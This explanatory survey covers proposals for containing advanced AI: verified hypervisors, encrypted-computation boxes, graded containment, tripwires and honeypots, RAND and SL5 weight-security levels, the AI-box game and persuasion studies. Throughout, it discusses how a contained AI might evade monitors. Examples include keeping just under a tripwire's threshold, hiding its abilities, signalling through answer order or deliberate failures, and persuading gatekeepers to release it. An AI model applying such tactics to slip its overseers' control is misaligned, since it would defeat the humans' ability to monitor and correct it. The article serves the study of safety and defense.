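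Mickens and colleagues also want formal verification of the hypervisor, meaning a mathematical proof that its code meets a precise specification. A proof can cover all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs to a function that takes two 64-bit numbers, whereas testing can try only a sample. One of their precedents is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers proved that it has no memory errors of certain kinds and meets its specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years.

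In the project Anthropic described there, Claude worked with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Where the code had a bug, Claude fixed it and wrote a proof for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which ordinary tests would rarely try. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct.

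This makes a verified hypervisor look much more feasible than it did when Guillotine appeared in 2025. But the guarantees apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux, whereas a Guillotine hypervisor runs on several cores at once and operates real devices. Most of the proofs also concern crashes, and a hypervisor that never crashes and handles memory perfectly could still leak information by sending its logs to the wrong person.

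A proof also covers only what its specification includes. seL4's developers proved their code correct on a mathematical model of the processor, but that model leaves out bit flips in physical memory, and it leaves out how long an operation takes unless somebody adds timing. Lampson's problem with lists of channels applies here too, since a proof covers only the channels somebody thought of.

Somebody has to decide what a program should do before anyone can prove that it does it. In *Cyber Defence*, an article on companies that want to verify the world's software, Metz notes that verified applications may still behave unexpectedly because designers cannot foresee everything that will happen in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes the same difficulty in cryptography, where machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording and human experts often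 have to check that wording.

That matters even more if an AI helps to verify its own container. The keepers could safely accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, because the checking program rejects invalid steps whoever wrote them. But they could not safely accept the AI's specification without checking it themselves, because a single missing condition could leave a way out even if the proof is valid.

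The checker is also software. Lean, the proof checker that confirmed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, has had bugs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. That proof is about 17 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read. Lean's central checking program has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The case for independent failures is stronger here than for the layers of a container, because the versions are small and all do the same well-defined task.

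### Computing on encrypted data

Under a verified hypervisor, the AI still runs as an ordinary computation, and the heat, radio signals and delays it produces depend on what it is computing. Christiano proposed encrypting the computation so that the machine running the AI would reveal nothing about the computation.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose the owner of two numbers, 12 and 25, wants a computer to add them without revealing either one to it. The owner adds a secret 40 to the first and a secret 61 to the second, keeps the last two digits of each result, and sends 52 and 86. The computer adds these to get 138 and returns the last two digits, 38. The owner subtracts both secrets, which gives −63, and adds 100 to get 37, the correct sum. The computer handled only numbers that looked random.

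This toy scheme can only add. A *fully* homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply, which is enough to run any program for a fixed number of steps. Addition and multiplication can even handle the choices between two courses that programs constantly make, though one of Christiano's readers doubted it. If *b* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the formula *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* gives *x* when the answer is yes and *y* when it is no. The computer calculates both results, and the choice between them stays encrypted. It performs the same operations in the same order whatever the AI computes, so the AI can't send a signal by working harder or finishing early. Lampson's supervisor had to add pointless disk operations to hide a program's workload, which is unnecessary here because the workload doesn't vary.

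The scheme uses two keys. Anyone may have the public key, which encrypts data and allows computation on it. Only the private key decrypts, and the keepers hold it well away from the machine. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The keepers encrypt the AI and whatever data it needs.
2. The machine runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time and stores its encrypted answer.
3. The keepers destroy the AI.
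4. The machine runs a checking program on the answer, which is still encrypted.
5. The keepers decrypt one bit, the checker's verdict. They decrypt the answer only if it passed.

Christiano argues that the box prevents the encrypted AI from having any detectable effect on the world until the keepers decrypt something. If the AI had an effect that anyone could detect with feasible computing power, that person could tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, which the encryption makes infeasible.

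A good question for such a box has one correct answer that a simple program can verify. For example, the keepers could ask for the two prime factors of a very large number, and the program would multiply them to check the answer. The program should also require the smaller factor first, because otherwise the AI could send one bit of information through its choice of order. The AI can also send a bit through the result of the check, because it can fail deliberately by giving a wrong answer.

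Christiano's more ambitious proposal was for the AI to submit the code of a second AI, with the checker verifying a proof that the second AI was friendly, meaning that it would reliably act in humanity's interest. The first person to respond to the post thought it very unlikely that people would know how to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they knew how to build a friendly one. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but agreed that the weak point was the test rather than the box. Nobody has a definition of friendliness precise enough for a program to check. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, therefore assumes that the box works. It imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose owner can filter its messages in any way, and considers what use the owner could get from it.

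The private key is another weak point. The keepers have to use it at least once, and the computer that does so gives off heat and radio signals, from which a powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key. Christiano suggested doing this step on a quantum computer. He thought a formal proof of security would require the keepers to shred the key, and they would then need a new cryptographic tool to reveal the approved answer. A simpler danger, as one reader pointed out, is that a curious keeper who has the key can decrypt an answer even after it fails the check.

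A better scheme would replace the private key with one that opens only answers that passed. Cryptographic obfuscation could in theory provide this. It scrambles a program so that people can run it without seeing inside, so the program can contain a secret key and still limit what anyone does with it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that the most established methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. He describes a newer method that is much faster but rests on less tested assumptions. That method was also still infeasible in July 2026.

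Slow computation has held back the whole idea. The first fully homomorphic scheme was about a year old when Christiano wrote, and he called the known schemes very inefficient. Babcock and colleagues later ranked encrypted computation among the most burdensome kinds of containment. Faster schemes now exist, but encrypted computation is still far slower than ordinary computation. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours. With a million-fold slowdown, it would take nearly four months. Such delays might be tolerable for one very valuable question, but not for daily research on a large model.

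### Encryption that an AI might break

Christiano's guarantee holds only while certain mathematical problems stay too hard to solve. Experts have tried and failed to solve such problems, which is the main evidence that they are hard enough for ordinary uses of encryption. This evidence is weaker for a box meant to hold an AI cleverer than the experts.

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency had already described the discovery as new and "valid"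 and said that it concerned algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. It is unclear from these statements whether any homomorphic scheme is affected. But the findings show that AI models can find mathematical weaknesses in widely used cryptography that those working publicly to defend it had missed, and anyone relying on a cryptographic box has to assume that this will not happen to its encryption scheme.

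Anthropic's lattice results, which the companies say are unrelated, bear more directly on the box. The security of homomorphic encryption generally rests on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some schemes use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make computation faster. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows roughly like *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of the problem, which is much slower growth than that of earlier methods. Ignoring constants, increasing *n* from 256 to 65,536 raises the running time from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, whereas the time for a method that takes 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

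The attack's constants are so large that it is useless in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current standards. The group expects improvements but does not know whether they will ever threaten practical systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use structures of size 256 to 1,024, much smaller than the attack needs. Homomorphic schemes commonly use larger structures, so they need a separate assessment.

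Other papers in the same release strengthened the case for encryption based on unstructured lattices, but a cryptographic box that used it would be slow. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin said that the efficient homomorphic schemes use structured lattices, while the one the attack doesn't affect is very inefficient. A cautious developer would therefore choose the slower scheme, even though the computation was already too slow. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, proposes a box with perfect secrecy, which means that encrypted data reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. No mathematical discovery could undo this, but the post only describes a plan.

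If somebody broke the encryption, the AI would still be running inside the scheme, with no more direct access to the world than before. But anyone with a copy of the encrypted files could then read the AI's code and every answer that failed the check. A copy made today might become readable in ten years, so the keepers would have to destroy the rejected answers and guard the encrypted AI as closely as an unencrypted one.

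## Published guidelines: grades of containment, tripwires and limited use

The designs described so far range from an ordinary sandbox to a computation that runs entirely under encryption, and a developer has to decide which of them a given AI needs. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues tried to turn the research into practical advice. They divide containment into seven subproblems:

1. *Threat modeling*: working out what the AI might want and what it might be able to do.
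2. *The tradeoff between security and usability*: deciding how much inconvenience a given level of risk justifies.
3. *Concrete mechanisms*: choosing and combining barriers such as sandboxes, virtual machines and air gaps.
4. *Sensitive information*: deciding what to keep from the AI.
5. *Human factors*: protecting the people around the AI from stress, mistakes and manipulation.
6. *Tripwires*: monitors that stop the AI when they detect a set warning sign.
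7. *Graceful degradation*: arranging the barriers so that one failure does not open the container.

Most designs deal with only one or two of these. Yampolskiy's safe questions, for instance, protect people from persuasive answers but do not secure the graphics processors the AI runs on.

For threat modeling, the guidelines borrow a list of six "cognitive superpowers" from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014): improving intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI good at planning and hacking might escape through software flaws, and skill in technology might also help it find unexpected physical channels. An AI skilled at social manipulation could manipulate its keepers directly. The remaining abilities would help it make the keepers tempting offers or serious threats.

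The threat also depends on how fast the AI's abilities grow. If they grow gradually, researchers can run experiments to learn how dangerous the AI is. But if an AI can improve itself, and each improvement helps it find the next, it may become too capable between tests for its container to hold. Babcock and colleagues therefore consider self-modification especially important to monitor.

The guidelines' criteria for a container are soundness, breadth and usability. A design is *sound* if, after enough review and perhaps a few simple repairs, it is secure and independent experts trust it. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests rehearsals in which a security researcher takes the AI's place and tries to get out. An escape proves that the container is unsound, but a failed attempt shows only that it can hold that researcher.

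*Breadth* means that the guidance covers all reasonable scenarios, since nobody knew in 2017 whether the first AGI would come from a company or a university, how large the team would be or which algorithms it would use. *Usability* matters because researchers work around tools that hinder their work. Babcock and colleagues expect this mainly with containers that are incompatible with researchers' software or tedious to configure. If a library that researchers need won't run inside the sandbox, for example, somebody may temporarily switch the sandbox off.

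### Light, medium and heavy containment

The guidelines sort containment measures by how much they cost the developer.

| Grade | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | An off switch within reach, firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Keeping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, extra supervisors who watch in real time and practice with drills, specialized hardware |
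| Heavy | A severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes/no answers in shuffled order, fully encrypted computation, a data center in a very inaccessible place |

A heavy measure can still be weak. A data center in Antarctica would be hard for an intruder to reach, but its AI could still talk to the people who work there. Measures can also move between grades. Babcock and colleagues class a reliable, fast container as medium until somebody makes it compatible with researchers' preferred software. Formal verification may also be moving to a lighter grade, now that an AI can write proofs that used to take experts years.

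Earlier research concentrated on heavy containment because it assumed that the contained system would be superintelligent. A superintelligence might be able to use any exploit that seems theoretically possible, so its developers need strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around the container. The known ways of providing such reasons make research very slow. A developer who accepts this delay while rivals do not will fall behind, so Babcock and colleagues expect even responsible developers in a race to refuse the heavy measures designed for a superintelligence. They think such developers might accept measures that increase the resources needed by less than about tenfold. Encryption that slows a computation 10,000 times far exceeds that limit.

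Babcock and colleagues respond by using the lighter grades for more limited purposes. Light containment is for groups that do not yet have an AGI, and is meant to keep an unexpected one from escaping before they notice they have built it. Medium containment is for researchers who know their system may be close to human level. This is sensible as long as somebody recognizes when a system needs stronger containment. An AI that hid its abilities during tests could remain under light containment long after becoming too capable for it.

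The reasoning about races also assumes that rivals can avoid heavy containment. A law that required every developer to use it would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, at least among developers who obeyed. But it would not make the AI more useful, and developers outside the law's reach would gain an advantage.

### What a tripwire watches

Babcock and colleagues distinguish semantic tripwires from technical ones. A semantic tripwire monitors the AI's thoughts or plans, and might stop a run if the AI begins planning to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire monitors how the AI runs, and might stop it if the AI modifies itself or if code executes somewhere it shouldn't.

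Suppose researchers ask an AI to speed up a weather program, and it decides to hide a copy of itself in the new version. A semantic tripwire would look for that plan in the AI's reasoning. A technical tripwire could compare the code running on the machine with a list of approved code and stop the run at any mismatch. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposes such a tool to inspect a virtual machine while it is running or paused.

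Engineers can build a technical tripwire without knowing how the AI thinks, whereas a semantic one requires detailed knowledge of its algorithms and data. Since nobody had that knowledge of future AGIs in 2017, the guidelines advise researchers to begin with technical tripwires. Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which a semantic tripwire can check, though the written reasoning may omit part of what determined the answer. Technical tripwires can miss an AI that persuades a keeper through its approved answers, because it need not run any unauthorized code.

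Tripwires have to stay hidden from the AI, because an AI that knows the rules can stay just within them. Suppose a tripwire stops any AI whose memory use rises by 10% within an hour. An AI that has read this rule can increase its memory use by 9% an hour and double it in about eight hours without triggering the tripwire. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend placing detection systems in the outer layers of the container and keeping their details out of any memory the AI can read. Programmers already use assert statements, which are similar to semantic tripwires and halt a program if a stated condition is false. But an ordinary assert statement is part of the program it checks, so an AI that could read its own code would find it.

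False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose one run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a tripwire stops 99% of dangerous runs and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs it will stop about 100 harmless runs and probably the one dangerous run, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. Researchers who lose a day's work to each alarm will soon want to switch the tripwire off. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers might do this, or ignore the alarms, "to disastrous effect". A less sensitive tripwire would interrupt researchers less often but would probably also miss more dangerous runs. Developers could instead make the tripwire harder to switch off, much as Guillotine makes isolation harder to loosen than to tighten.

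The guidelines also suggest that a tripwire might have to censor its report, because a full record of an attempted escape could include text the AI wrote to influence whoever investigated the alarm.

### Honeypots and test questions

*Superintelligence 13*, an online summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes tripwires as tests that the keepers run without the AI's knowledge. These tests may examine its behavior, its abilities or the content of its thinking. The keepers can also set honeypots, which are opportunities to misbehave, meant to tempt a dangerous AI into revealing itself. For example, they might leave what looks like an unguarded network connection and shut down any AI that tries to use it.

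Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered honeypots for an Oracle but conceded that a superintelligence would recognize one. The keepers would learn very little if it left the bait alone, because a well-behaved AI and a cunning one would both do that. Honeypots can still expose a hostile AI that is not yet clever enough to recognize them. They might also deter one that suspects some openings are bait but can't tell which. If nine of ten apparent ways out are honeypots, an AI that picks one at random has a 90% chance of getting caught.

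The random checks on an Oracle's answers described earlier contain no bait for it to recognize, because the keepers choose which answers to check only after the Oracle has given them. If an Oracle lies in a fraction *f* of its answers, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the lies is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1%, 100 checks miss every lie about 37% of the time, and 300 checks about 5% of the time. Random checks will therefore soon catch an Oracle that lies habitually, however clever it is, but they would probably miss a single well-timed lie.

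### A container modeled on a nuclear plant

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, combined all the containment ideas he could find into one system, with levels of defense like those of a nuclear power plant. A plant uses a chain reaction but keeps it from running out of control. Turchin compares that runaway reaction to an AI that improves itself without limit. His four levels are:

1. *Safe design.* Commercial reactors mostly use low-enriched uranium, which helps to make a large nuclear explosion impossible. An AI should similarly have goals and an internal structure that make it halt or report an error when something goes wrong.
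2. *Monitoring and shutdown.* When detectors in a reactor register too many neutrons, rods drop in to slow the reaction. In an AI, circuit breakers would respond to signs of self-improvement or rebellion.
3. *Barriers against escape.* A concrete building surrounds the reactor. The AI's equivalents are isolation from the internet, limited outputs and simulated worlds.
4. *Measures outside the container.* People near a damaged plant evacuate or take iodine tablets. Against an escaped AI, Turchin suggests a hidden switch that turns it off if it reads a certain string of data, or a second AI whose only goal is to stop the first.

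Turchin puts most of his hope in the first two levels. He thinks that keepers who need the third have most likely failed already, and gives that level about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The fourth is even more speculative, and he concedes that a second AI might lead to a war between the two AIs.

The second level is meant to catch the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an apparently cooperative AI turns against its keepers. Turchin credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with noticing that such an AI has a brief period of weakness. It can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so a monitor may be able to read that decision. The period could be as short as a millisecond, so another program would have to do the monitoring, using a log that the AI cannot alter. Turchin would also plant decoys, such as fake source code or an easy way to get more memory.

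An AI that is not yet superintelligent also has trouble improving itself in secret. Some of the most effective methods involve testing a copy of the AI, and an AI that built a model of itself would more than double its use of computing power, which a technical tripwire could detect. Turchin admits that the semantic side of the scheme is weaker, because AI systems may act effectively without forming a readable plan. For example, a chess program can win by searching through possible moves without representing anything a person would call a plan.

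Turchin's estimate of the whole system's strength is optimistic. He assumes about 30 independent measures, each with a 90% chance of failing, which gives a 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, chance that all of them fail. His abstract counts more than 50 measures, which would reduce the figure to about 0.5%. Both figures depend on the measures failing independently, which is doubtful when one intelligent attacker faces them all. Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's objection that an agent with enough power could get through all the stages. He concludes that the system could make an AI of about human level safer but could not hold a superintelligence, so its main purpose is to keep a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent.

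The nuclear comparison also shows how people undermine their own safeguards. According to Turchin, the Chernobyl reactor had no containment building, its emergency generators were off, and its shutdown rods briefly increased the reaction before slowing it. The disaster began while staff were simulating an accident. A test that deliberately puts an AI in a dangerous situation could go wrong in the same way.

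An AI container would need an equivalent of a reactor's steady operating level. Turchin suggests a *safe operating threshold*, below which an AI is useful but unable to break out. He puts the safe level at around the ability of ten people working together and considers anything above that of 1,000 people unsafe. He calls the lower figure an intuitive bet, based on how many people a manager typically supervises in a small organization. Group size is also a crude measure, since ten skilled hackers threaten a container much more than a hundred skilled cooks do. Keepers would need to measure the specific abilities that help an AI escape, but an AI could hide those abilities and appear to be below the threshold.

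### Why the number of runs matters

Turchin expects any containment system to fail eventually, so he proposes using a full AGI only a limited number of times. He calls each use a "tick", which might be one answer from an Oracle or one move by a chess program. If each run has a probability *p* of causing a leak, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

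| Chance of a leak per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A container that holds in 99.9% of runs has about a 63% chance of leaking at least once in 1,000 runs. To keep the total risk to 1%, its keepers could use it only ten times. Turchin gives a more hopeful example, in which an Oracle has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a tragic error each time it is used. Its keepers could use it 1,000 times with about a 90% chance of avoiding any such error. He thinks a modest number of answers might be enough for problems such as aging or interstellar travel, so the container wouldn't have to be perfect.

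The calculation assumes that runs are independent and that each has the same chance of a leak. That is reasonable if leaks come from accidents, such as a technician occasionally forgetting to disconnect a cable. It is less reasonable if leaks depend on whether a particular AI can defeat a particular container. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the container has a flaw the AI can exploit, and that the AI would exploit it on the first run. The total risk is then 0.1% after one run and still 0.1% after 1,000. But if the AI learns from each run, or waits for a careless keeper, later runs could be more dangerous than early ones. A long record without leaks is therefore good evidence that accidents are unlikely, but weaker evidence that a patient AI will stay contained.

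Limiting the runs also encourages keepers to get more out of each one. Turchin suggests asking an Oracle once for the code of a narrow AI that searches for life-extending drugs, then using that AI as often as needed. This requires only one AGI run, but the answer is a whole program instead of a few bits. That program could contain hidden instructions, and the keepers would run it outside the container.

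Turchin estimates that building his full system could take hundreds or thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars. It would also leave a careful project at a disadvantage, because if its contained AI cannot gain power over other AIs, a less careful project may release a dangerous one first. He adds that good containment might encourage riskier experiments, much as he believes safety equipment encourages people to ride faster.

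### Security levels for model weights

More recent guidance comes largely from people who want to stop thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), concerns the theft, copying or imitation of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The report lists 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop:

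- *SL1*: amateurs.
- *SL2*: professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts.
- *SL3*: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- *SL4*: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies.
- *SL5*: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Each level keeps the measures of the levels below it and adds more. Developers at SL2 keep weights on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3 they add two independent layers of security and honeypots for human intruders, and at SL4 they use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored.

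These levels grade a system by the strength of the attacker, while light, medium and heavy containment grade it by cost to the developer. RAND also treats the model as the thing to protect and people as the attackers, but many of the barriers also work when the model is the attacker. A limit on the flow of data slows the removal of the weights whether a spy or the model is sending them. At 10 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than three years to send. A persuasive message of 1,000 characters would take a tenth of a second, so the limit does almost nothing to stop an AI from influencing people.

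A similar gap appears in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. A slow connection protects only large secrets, and some of these insights are so compact that a person can pass them on in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen.

A nonprofit project called the SL5 Task Force is working out what the highest level would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, was published in March. No particular incident prompted the draft, whereas some developers made changes after AI models broke out of tests later in 2026. The draft assumes an attack lasting years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new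 buildings and chips, because the Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a company develops its most sensitive models on a network with no external connections. Inside that network, the computers that hold the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights in even if other defenses fail. Anyone who needs to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted media. Research experiments designed by a model run with few privileges on separate physical or virtual machines outside the enclaves. A model that took over one of those machines would still be inside the air-gapped network and would not have direct access to its own weights.

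Thiergart and colleagues name misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They note that defenses against hostile states also cover much of this threat, but the draft contains no measures specific to it. Its coverage of the seven subproblems is therefore uneven:

| Subproblem | What the SL5 draft provides |
|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A detailed picture of state attackers and a brief mention of misaligned AI |
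| Security and usability | Strict rules near the weights and looser ones for experiments |
| Concrete mechanisms | Air gaps, signed code, data limits, shielded rooms and requirements for new chips |
| Sensitive information | Protection of secrets from outsiders, and screening of incoming data for attacks on the AI |
| Human factors | Vetting and monitoring of staff, with two people present in sensitive areas |
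| Tripwires | Intrusion alarms and monitoring aimed mainly at people |
| Graceful degradation | Overlapping barriers, including pairs of encryption devices from different suppliers |

The draft is strongest on concrete mechanisms and graceful degradation, where a barrier against spies often also works against an AI. It offers less on sensitive information, because it screens for data that could corrupt a model, not for psychology texts or clues about the container. Thiergart and colleagues also say the best available screening is not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

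The aims of the two fields overlap. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the Task Force's senior director, lists as a goal containing the risk of losing control of AI, to buy time for technical alignment work. That is close to what Yampolskiy hoped containment would do. But the draft's rules for staff mainly address people who might betray the company or act alone. Vetting can identify an employee with large debts or ties to a foreign government, and a second person in the room can stop a lone thief. An AI could instead try to persuade two loyal employees that opening the container is right.

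## The human operator as a way out

Somebody has to read what the AI writes, maintain its machines and decide whether to release it, so every useful container includes people who can get around the other barriers without breaking them. A loyal employee can open the container as easily as a traitor can, so designers treat these people as components that may fail.

The AI may persuade a gatekeeper that releasing it is right, or trick somebody into releasing it by accident. Babcock and colleagues point out that the act that frees an AI can look harmless, especially to a person who doesn't know why plugging in a certain cable matters. Somebody may also release it without any prompting from the AI, because they think confining it is wrong or because a rival laboratory has paid them. The AI's owner may release it with full authority by connecting it to the internet for profit.

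These failures need different precautions. Background checks may reveal an employee who takes bribes, and a label on a cable may prevent an accident, but neither helps when an honest, well-informed gatekeeper changes their mind. Much of the argument about whether that could happen goes back to a game.

### The AI-box experiment

In the early 2000s, people who favored boxing an AI told Yudkowsky that nothing it said could make them release it against their will. He offered to play the AI himself, and wrote in 2002 that the point was to show they were wrong.

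The players talked by private text chat for at least two hours. Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March 2002, would receive $10 if he kept the AI in the box. David McFadzean would receive $20 in July. Both let it out. Yudkowsky then wrote rules for later games:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character or simply refusing to be convinced.
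- The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricks do not count.
- One gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and may not consult a committee.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the story skips ahead a week.
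- Neither player reveals what happened, apart from the outcome, unless both agree.

In his later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won one, lost two and then stopped. By his own account, the AI got out in three of the five games overall.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit and against gatekeepers he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that he got out many times but not every time. In 2013, Tuxedage reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He had lost a game earlier that year and lost two more soon afterward, and he thinks that gatekeepers should win by default. Datawitch,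 in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, the AI player gave up.

If these reports are accurate, some people who felt certain that they would keep the AI in the box let it out after a few hours of conversation with another human, which is a good reason to distrust such certainty. But the reports are weak evidence of how often gatekeepers give way. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because the first two opponents had said that they could not imagine being persuaded, while the last three seemed merely curious to Yudkowsky, who played them because the money tempted him. Gatekeepers who win easily may also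 never report it, as a commenter on Datawitch's post suggested after winning easily and not reporting it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy of these games makes their results harder to interpret. In a July 2002 email, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would tell themselves it would not have convinced them. He was probably right, but without transcripts nobody can check why a gatekeeper gave in. Every gatekeeper knows that there is no real AI, and one might concede out of exhaustion or to make other people take the danger seriously. When people suspected cheating, Yudkowsky replied that the AI player could not break the rules without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent "shows something in itself". Perhaps it does, but agreeing to lose a game is a much smaller concession than agreeing to release a dangerous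 machine. One of Datawitch's readers proposed a sensible compromise, in which a trusted third party reads the log and reports only a few facts, such as whether there was a bribe. Tuxedage's win as the AI came close to this, because an outsider read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

The game is harder for the AI than real life in some respects. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human player, might have months instead of hours, and could win by trickery. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a gatekeeper who accepted an invention that would have been an escape in reality but did not count as one under the rules. The game is easier in other respects, because a real gatekeeper could leave the room, ask a colleague or take a real week to think. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage's AI later said that, after a fair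 amount of thought, he no longer endorsed the decision.

### Controlled studies of persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, avoided several of these problems. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a commercial AI model, chosen at random. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

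| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally sent almost 300 words in under a second. It lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed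 and length, about 55 words every minute and a half.

Other studies examined AIs that mislead people. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Participants trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had argued against the theory. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people paid for persuading others. The models were more persuasive, but over repeated interactions participants followed their advice less once it was clearly unreliable.

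### From a changed opinion to an open container

Unlike a gatekeeper, these participants had no duty to resist, had received no warning about the persuader, and could change their minds without irreversible consequences. A gatekeeper who rates the case for release at 10 out of 100 will still refuse after a 13-point increase, but one who starts at 80 might not. The average also hides some complete reversals. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders.

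In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behavior by giving 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. So the AI could change what people did with their own money, at least when the sum was small and the cause was popular. But earlier research that the paper cites found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated, so the result may not apply to a gatekeeper who would be breaking a rule.

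The opinion studies are more relevant when the gatekeeper's job is to form an opinion, for example on whether test results show that the AI is safe. Their findings on accuracy are discouraging, because participants' sense of whether the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for containment than it would be for an election campaign, because opening a container takes only a moment and may be impossible to undo.

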